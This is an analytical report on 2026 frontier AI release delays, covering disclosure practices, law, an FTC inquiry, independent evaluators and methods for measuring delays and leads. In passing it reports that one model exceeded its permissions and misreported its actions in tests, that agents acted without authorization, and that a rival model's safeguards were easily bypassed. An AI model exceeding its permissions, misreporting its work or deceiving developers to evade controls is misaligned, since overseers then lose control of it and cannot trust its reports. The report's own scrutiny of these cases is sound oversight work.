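Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that a developer can publish dated, checkable goals. In February 2026, Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 for its internal testing to become as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find them. It also explained how it would measure success. The archive keeps the original wording and records that Anthropic finished on 6 October, almost three months early. A similar record of planned releases would let outsiders calculate delays without relying on leaks.

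### Where the news comes out

An executive can disclose a delay quickly on social media, but a post has little room for detail. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". Axios took this as a sign that Astra was misaligned. In its longer announcements, OpenAI placed more emphasis on Astra's hacking ability and the break-in at Hugging Face.

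A company can explain more in a blog post, as Anthropic did on 1 September when it revealed that it had temporarily paused some advanced training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, so the pause would have surprised anyone relying on that statement.

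System cards usually contain the most evidence, but developers publish them at launch, so a cancelled model normally never gets one. Reports on a company's overall risk fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased model under the name "Model 2". In mid-July only Anthropic's staff were using this model, which the company considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Readers can't tell from the code name whether Anthropic had planned to sell the model.

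Leaks can reveal what a company would rather not announce. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. These accounts are hard to check because the sources were anonymous and described a general problem rather than a particular missed launch.

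An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills for the article that the company had delayed a model's initial training to allow for more security. The article appeared on 24 November, six days before Dario Amodei announced the delay himself.

By then Anthropic also had public shareholders to consider, because its shares had started trading on 19 November. American securities law requires a listed company to describe its main risks in regular filings, and investors can sue over misleading statements. The law has no special rule for delayed AI models, so much depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider the delay important. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although the rumours about encryption may explain part of the rise.

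Securities filings carry more legal risk than blog posts, so companies write them more carefully. But filings are for shareholders, who mainly need to know how a delay might affect revenue. A company could meet that need without disclosing which safety test its model had failed.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November runs to more than 4,000 words and is largely about the laws he wants Congress to pass. It also disclosed three separate delays:

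| | General release of new frontier models | Staff use of one frontier model | Training of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic did | Paused it, pushing back some launches | Limited use and delayed full access | Moved the start from November to January |
| Reason | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | It wanted more testing and stronger monitoring and controls | It wanted to protect the weights better and improve alignment |
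| Length | Until the classifiers improve | Not reported | At least six weeks |
| Who decides when to resume | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The first delay happened because Anthropic found its classifiers below its standard. No such finding led to the training delay. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

News reports mixed these decisions together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and limiting employees' use of it, and that this would give researchers six more weeks. Johnson treated three decisions as one and applied the six weeks to a release. The confusion is understandable, because in the passage Johnson quoted, Amodei described the release pause and the limits on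 staff use one after the other without naming a model.

Other outlets reported only part of the news. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News described the training delay but not the paused releases. Eadicicco presented the essay as announcing a pause in releases. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) focused on training and briefly mentioned the paused releases.

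*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) accurately distinguishes the training delay from the release pause, but a customer who read only the headline might have expected to buy a new model in January. Anthropic plans only to begin pretraining that month, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company will then have to train the model further and test it, so customers will probably wait months more. Models that Anthropic has already trained could come out sooner, whenever the classifiers are ready.

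Starting training six weeks late may also delay the product by less than six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report, quotes a footnote in which Amodei said that smaller-scale research was continuing. He expected this research to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay".

The planned start date is vague too. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, training was due to begin between 20 and 30 November. If the delay is longer, the planned date could have been earlier in November.

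Amodei's condition for starting training in January was that Anthropic be satisfied with its own progress, but he could have given a clearer one. The company had already listed some of the work it planned, including setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own. It could have promised not to start training until the clusters were running, and an evaluator could have confirmed in one visit that they were.

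### Delayed or cancelled

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions in tests. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, while AFP and others called it a cancellation.

"Cancelled" describes GPT-6.1 more accurately than "delayed", because OpenAI said it would not release the model. Customers waiting for something better than GPT-6 Astra still experienced a delay, which ended when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can prevent this confusion by stating whether it still plans to release the same model, a retrained version, or only a successor.

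The distinction also affects any count of delays. Someone who treats GPT-6.1 as delayed until GPT-6.2's release will record a delay of definite length, while someone who treats it as cancelled will not.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written disclosure rules for the largest developers:

- California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires published safety frameworks, a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days.
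- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
- Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.
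- The European Union's code of practice asks for reports of serious incidents as well as the safety framework and the risk report for each new model. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

None of these duties requires a developer to tell the public that it has postponed or cancelled a model. Developers report on individual models when they release them, so a developer that cancels a release usually has nothing to file. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it publishes its assessments when a model launches. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only in some cases.

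Officials may still learn about an unreleased model. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. Developers must also notify the European Commission of a model that crosses the EU's computing threshold, which could happen before they decide whether to launch it. Neither rule requires developers to announce a missed launch date.

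An incident can also bring a model to officials' attention. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception in tests designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI found GPT-6.1's deception in evaluations, so the published facts do not show that the company had to report the model.

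A delay can leave customers with older information about a product they already use. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the European reports on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. If OpenAI postpones the new model, the old report could stay out of date for longer than intended, unless the company reconsiders. It would still have to update the report if something seriously undermined its reasons for accepting the risk.

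The simplest legal change would be to require a short notice whenever a developer stops a planned release because of a severe risk. Lawmakers would have to define "planned", since companies abandon many experimental models they never meant to sell. The definition could start with models a developer has already given to outside customers or publicly promised.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

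In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

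The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. It considers claims deceptive if they are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Leaving out a fact can also be deceptive if that makes the rest of the message misleading.

Under these rules, companies have no general duty to announce delays. A developer that quietly cancels a model it never advertised probably misleads no customers. But if a developer claims to hold every model until its safeguards pass testing, then sells one whose safeguards failed, the FTC could use the developer's own test results against it.

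Amodei made such claims in Anthropic's November announcement, writing that the company had paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". When Anthropic resumes those releases, customers can reasonably assume that the classifiers have reached that standard. They would have to trust the company on this, although the FTC could demand the test results.

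The inquiry might also make companies say less. It is easier to show that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer may prefer "we take safety seriously" to a named test and a pass mark. The FTC could reduce this effect by concentrating on false claims and treating honest, well-documented changes of plan leniently. The investigation does not itself establish that either company broke the law.

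### Good reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

Security is a strong reason to withhold details of a delay caused by weak classifiers. A published list of attacks that the new classifiers miss might also help people attack models already on sale. Publishing details of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. In both cases, the developer has good reason to fix the problem before disclosing the details.

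Commercial secrecy is also somewhat understandable. A rival that knows when Anthropic will start training can estimate how long it has to catch up. Secrecy about a lead could sometimes even make the race safer, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests. A company may also fear that a frank announcement will draw more criticism than its competitors' silence.

These reasons apply much more strongly to some facts than to others. Attackers gain almost nothing from learning whether a company has delayed training or release, or who will decide when to resume. The original launch date may be sensitive during the delay, but it is much less so after the product comes out, and the company could then publish it in the system card. The detailed finding needs the most protection, but the company can show it to an evaluator without publishing it.

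### What outside evaluators can check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

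The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion on their own, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access.

However, METR relied only on Anthropic's report for its review and described the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions.

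On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun working with employee-like access, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluating its work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR's six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

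METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Closer access had let the evaluators learn more, but it also meant Anthropic had more to redact. METR could at least disclose that redactions had happened and describe the kinds of evidence missing.

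The same assessment shows what private access can add. Anthropic's public report said AI had sped up the company's research by less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, found that the private version was less certain and said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible but more reassuring than the private wording.

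The difference mattered because Anthropic used this speed-up as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Constantin reported that Anthropic has since said it meets its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

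Before the team arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of them. Gyges thought the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many such evaluators. He also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away whatever authority it had.

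METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, and METR criticized Anthropic again in October. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish criticism but cannot make Anthropic hold a model back, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

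Embedded evaluators could still make announcements of delays much more credible. When Amodei promised in September to admit them, he said their role would include verifying that the company kept its safety commitments. For the November delays, METR could confirm, without publishing the test, that training had not started and that the classifiers had failed a test Anthropic set beforehand. In January, METR could report whether Anthropic had finished the security work it listed. METR's published reviews so far have covered the risks from Anthropic's models and the speed of its research, not its reasons for particular delays.

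## Measuring a delay against competitors' timelines

An evaluator can confirm that a developer held a model back, but the length of the delay depends on which start and end dates the evaluator uses. Anthropic's hold on its Mythos-class models lasted nine weeks by one count and fifteen by another. To compare a hold with a rival's progress, the evaluator also has to work out when the rival caught up, and benchmark scores allow only a rough estimate.

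### Choosing the dates

| Interval | What it requires | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned date to actual date | A launch date set before the problem arose | Companies rarely publish these dates, and often set optimistic ones |
| End of training to release | The day training finished | It includes ordinary testing and product work |
| First staff use to release | The day staff got the model | Staff may start with an unfinished version |
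| Limited preview to general availability | Two public dates | A company may run a preview to find bugs or ration chips |
| Release to a rival's match (the catch-up time) | A test that both models have taken | The rival may have had an equal model in private for months |

Only the gap between the planned and actual release dates measures a delay directly. The time from training, staff use or a preview to launch includes work the developer would have done anyway, so estimating a delay from it requires subtracting the time a similar model normally takes. If a developer usually takes 40 days from first staff use to launch but takes 100 for one model, the delay is about 60 days. Normal times vary, so a difference of a week or two may be ordinary variation.

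### The cases side by side

In October 2026, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post on X. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June. The article's headline gives the interval as four months. It was 105 days, or about three and a half months, from 24 February, when staff began using an early version, to 9 June, when the public got Claude Fable 5.

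News reports also disagree about when restricted access to GPT-5.6 began, after OpenAI agreed to the government's request to offer the model only to partners at first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, covered the start of the preview on 26 June, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, covered the public launch on 9 July. But The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) put the start of restricted access in mid-June and described a "monthlong standoff".

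The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Sam Altman confirmed OpenAI had planned to launch gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in the week of 14 July 2025. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

| Case | Counted from | Counted to | Length | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models | First staff use, 24 February 2026 | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 105 days | Anthropic; Constantin | Staff had an early version |
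| Mythos-class models | Limited preview, 7 April | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 63 days | Anthropic | Fable 5 is a different model from the one in the preview |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview, 26 June 2026 | Public release, 9 July | 13 days | Constantin; Stan | OpenAI gave no earlier launch date |
| Seedance 2.0 | Chinese launch, 12 February 2026 | First countries abroad, by 25 March | At most 41 days | Screen Daily; CapCut | ByteDance never planned to launch everywhere at once |
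| Seedance 2.0 | Planned launch abroad, mid-March | First countries abroad, by 25 March | About 10 days | Unnamed people; CapCut | The planned date is vague, and the rollout was only partial |
| gpt-oss | Planned launch, week of 14 July 2025 | Release, 5 August | About 3 weeks | The Decoder | Small |
| gpt-oss | First planned launch, June 2025 | Release, 5 August | 5 to 9 weeks | OpenAI | OpenAI gave only the month |

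Seedance's foreign launch was delayed by 41 days if counted from the Chinese launch, or by 10 days if counted from the reported planned date. The 10-day figure is closer to the delay that copyright caused, because ByteDance had reportedly planned to leave about a month between the two launches. American users waited until 7 April, 54 days after the Chinese launch.

The end date of the Mythos delay is also debatable. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government's order led Anthropic to take it offline. Holmberg (2026) notes in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that officials eased the restrictions only around the start of July. Counting to 1 July, when customers regained access, adds 22 days that Anthropic did not choose.

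### GPT-4 and the shorter tests of 2025

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023, roughly seven months later. On launch day, Microsoft revealed that its new Bing chatbot ran on the model. The chatbot had opened to its first users on 7 February, so some people had been using GPT-4 under another name for five weeks.

Two years later, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a model due for release that month. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

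Automation can explain some of the change, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that took a team weeks in 2022. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People need time to think of new things to try, and an automated test checks only what its designers have already thought of.

None of the intervals in the table is as long as GPT-4's seven months, although Anthropic's 105 days are counted from first staff use and GPT-4's seven months from the end of training. OpenAI was also turning GPT-4 into a product during those months, and its competitors were further behind, so the longer interval does not show that OpenAI was more cautious in 2022.

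### Estimating a lead from scores

A capability lead is the time by which one developer's model is ahead of its rivals' on a stated measure. The simplest way to estimate it is to compare the dates when rival models reached the same score. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each major open model, he counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

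| Open model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The average of these five is 107 days, or about three and a half months. After each release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days on 3 December, when K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. Measured to 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service, the lag was 52 days.

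The other common method divides the difference in scores by the speed at which scores normally rise:

lead in months = gap in points ÷ points gained per month

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model has trailed the best closed one on this index by an average of 8 points, or about four months. That implies a pace of roughly 2 points a month, so the 5-point gap on 1 September 2026 put closed models about 2.5 months ahead.

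The error in the estimated 5-point gap is nearly as large as the gap itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38, or about 3.4 points either way on average. If both models in the comparison have independent errors of that size, the error in the gap is √(3.4² + 3.4²), or about 4.8 points. The true gap could then be between 0.2 and 9.8 points, which corresponds to a lead of between a few days and almost five months. The range would be narrower if flaws in the same tests had shifted both scores in the same direction.

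The pace of improvement is also uncertain. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. If the right pace is 1 point a month, a 5-point gap equals five months.

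Mozilla made a separate estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, using METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The best closed models completed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models did. Mozilla found that task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a lag of 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months. It doubled every 3.9 months for open models, which gives a lag of 3.1 months.

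Dividing a gap in test scores by a pace of progress assumes that each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property. His objection applies less to matching the dates when developers reached the same score, which requires only that the test rank the models correctly. Matching dates is the better method when a rival has already caught up, but it cannot measure how far behind a rival still is.

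### One model, several lags

Estimates of how far an open model trails closed ones can differ by months depending on the test, even for the same model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag with 70 short hacking tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks. The US government's CAISI (2026) estimated an overall lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro and later compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with American models.

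| Open model | Measure | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, general index | About 2 months |
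| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, simulated networks, compared with Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

AISI is more confident in the results from the short tasks because it has many more of them than simulated networks. A long attack also depends on planning, so a model that stalls halfway may be weak at planning rather than hacking. AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

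AISI estimates that open models' overall lag in hacking is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It describes this gap as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. A developer deciding how long to restrict a hacking-capable model should use this figure rather than an estimate of open models' general lag. The developer should also plan for the shorter end of the range, because an open model could arrive in four months, before defenders on a six-month schedule have finished.

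### What pretraining loss adds

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published their models' pretraining loss, which they used to keep private. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure anything the model learns afterwards, including much of its ability to write code and solve scientific problems.

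*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Measured by loss alone, o3 would have almost no lead over GPT-4o.

Loss also cannot show which of two companies is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

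Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. On this measure, a one-month delay now holds back about as much progress as a seven-month delay did before.

Their graph places each model at its release date, so it doesn't show how long the developer held back a finished model. A model that was ready in March and went on sale in June counts as progress made in June. This makes the developer's research look slower in the spring and faster in the summer than it was.

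A pause measured by loss could also look more complete than it is. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that each company commit to stop at certain levels, based on loss and other measurements, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies would then try to get more out of reinforcement learning. Their products would keep improving while loss stayed the same.

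### How much of its lead Anthropic gave up

Amodei wrote in his October post that Anthropic had probably "sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos-class models. One can test this claim by dividing the length of the delay by the length of the lead, measured from the day Anthropic could have launched to the day a rival began selling an equally capable model.

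The start and end of the interval are both uncertain. Anthropic could hardly have launched the model on 24 February, the day its staff got an early version, so 7 April, when outside partners got the model, is a more realistic start. The end depends on whether GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 or GPT-6 Astra was the first competing model to equal it.

| Rival | Public release in 2026 | Share of the lead used up, from 24 February | Share used up, from 7 April |
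|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 105 of 135 days (78%) | 63 of 93 days (68%) |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | 105 of 185 days (57%) | 63 of 143 days (44%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 105 of 191 days (55%) | 63 of 149 days (42%) |

GPT-5.6 probably didn't match Mythos Preview at hacking, since Sol had not built a complete attack by itself, as Mythos Preview had. It may still have ended Anthropic's commercial lead, because most customers don't buy models to attack browsers.

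GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, is a better candidate for comparison on hacking ability. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Z.ai also said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

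Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) then examined GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and grouped it with Mythos Preview as a model that can build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic had a reason to stress the danger, because it sells a competing model with stronger safeguards, but by calling a free model comparable it also conceded that it no longer had a lead.

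A month later, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported a more cautious assessment by the security company Irregular. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leading closed models. "Nearly equal" is a fair summary of the evidence.

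Anthropic expected rivals to need 6 to 12 months from April to build comparable models. If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, the first open one arrived in less than five months.

Amodei's claim is consistent with every row of the table. Anthropic's lead lasted three to six months, and the hold took up at least two fifths of it. However, one piece of evidence suggests the lead was shorter. AISI named both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as April models with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. AISI did not say the two were equal, but if they were, Anthropic had almost no lead left when it announced its model, and it gave up less by waiting than Amodei believes.

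Anthropic lost part of its market lead because of the hold, but its staff kept using the model during that time, so its research did not have to slow down. A forum essay, *Over eight months of progress in two*, estimated that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. But if "normal" meant the pace before Anthropic's speed doubled in late 2025, that progress would take only three months at the new pace.

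### Where the measurements go wrong

Rivals delay their models too. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during that time. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the model among August's releases, which is consistent with this timing. Without the delay, Anthropic's lead over GLM-5.3, counted from 7 April, would have been 129 days instead of 143. The government's request may similarly have added up to 13 days to the lead over GPT-5.6.

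Delays partly sustain one another, because each company that waits lengthens its competitors' leads, and they then lose less by waiting too. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of model weights. If other Chinese labs do the same, the time they take to catch up will partly reflect restraint, and analysts who treat it as a measure of skill will underestimate them.

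Public scores also leave out private models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier without announcing it. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for six weeks before it told anyone, and a rival could have done the same.

A general benchmark may barely measure the ability that caused the delay. Epoch AI built a separate index for hacking, and its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also counted newly recorded software flaws. Serious flaws from 21 major organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These counts depend on how hard people looked as well as how good the tools were, but they measure the relevant ability in real software.

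Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities from evaluators. Mozilla notes that the Artificial Analysis index scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers receive them, so when Fable 5's classifiers flag a question, the older model's answer is scored instead. A rival could therefore outscore Fable 5 on such a test without matching the underlying model's abilities. CyberGym results should be read with the same caution unless the testers say which safeguards were on.

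Old benchmarks cause another problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, weaker ones can close the gap in scores while the leaders improve in ways the test no longer detects.

Cancelled and unfinished products distort average delays. ChatGPT's adult mode was due in December 2025 and still had no launch date the following September, so a table of delays should list it as "at least eight months". Leaving it out because it has no end date would make delays look shorter than they are. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they use methods that count each patient up to the last day of observation. GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, so its delay will never have an end date.

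The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay. If Anthropic had tried to sell Mythos Preview in April, it might have run short of chips, or the government might have intervened two months sooner. The best substitute is a planned release date recorded before the problem arose. Among the four cases compared, only gpt-oss had a planned date that its developer confirmed.

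### What can be said about lost revenue

Amodei measured the loss from the Mythos hold in time. Estimating it in money from Anthropic's sales figures requires assuming how much an earlier release would have raised sales. Cloutier and colleagues put the company's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, or about $178 million a day. If selling the new model in April would have raised sales by 1%, a 63-day hold cost roughly $110 million, and if by 10%, about $1.1 billion. The August figure is probably too high for the spring, since Anthropic was growing fast, and nobody outside the company knows the right percentage.

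Some of that money was only postponed. A customer who subscribed in June instead of April paid for two fewer months, but Anthropic did not lose the customer. Others paid for an older Claude model in the meantime. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity when it launched Fable 5, so an earlier launch might have brought in little extra revenue. But a company that chose a competitor's product in May may have stayed with it for years, and multiplying by the days of delay would leave out that loss.

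The estimate for GPT-5.6 would be smaller because the preview lasted only 13 days and OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale. OpenAI lost no direct sales by delaying gpt-oss, which anyone can download for free.
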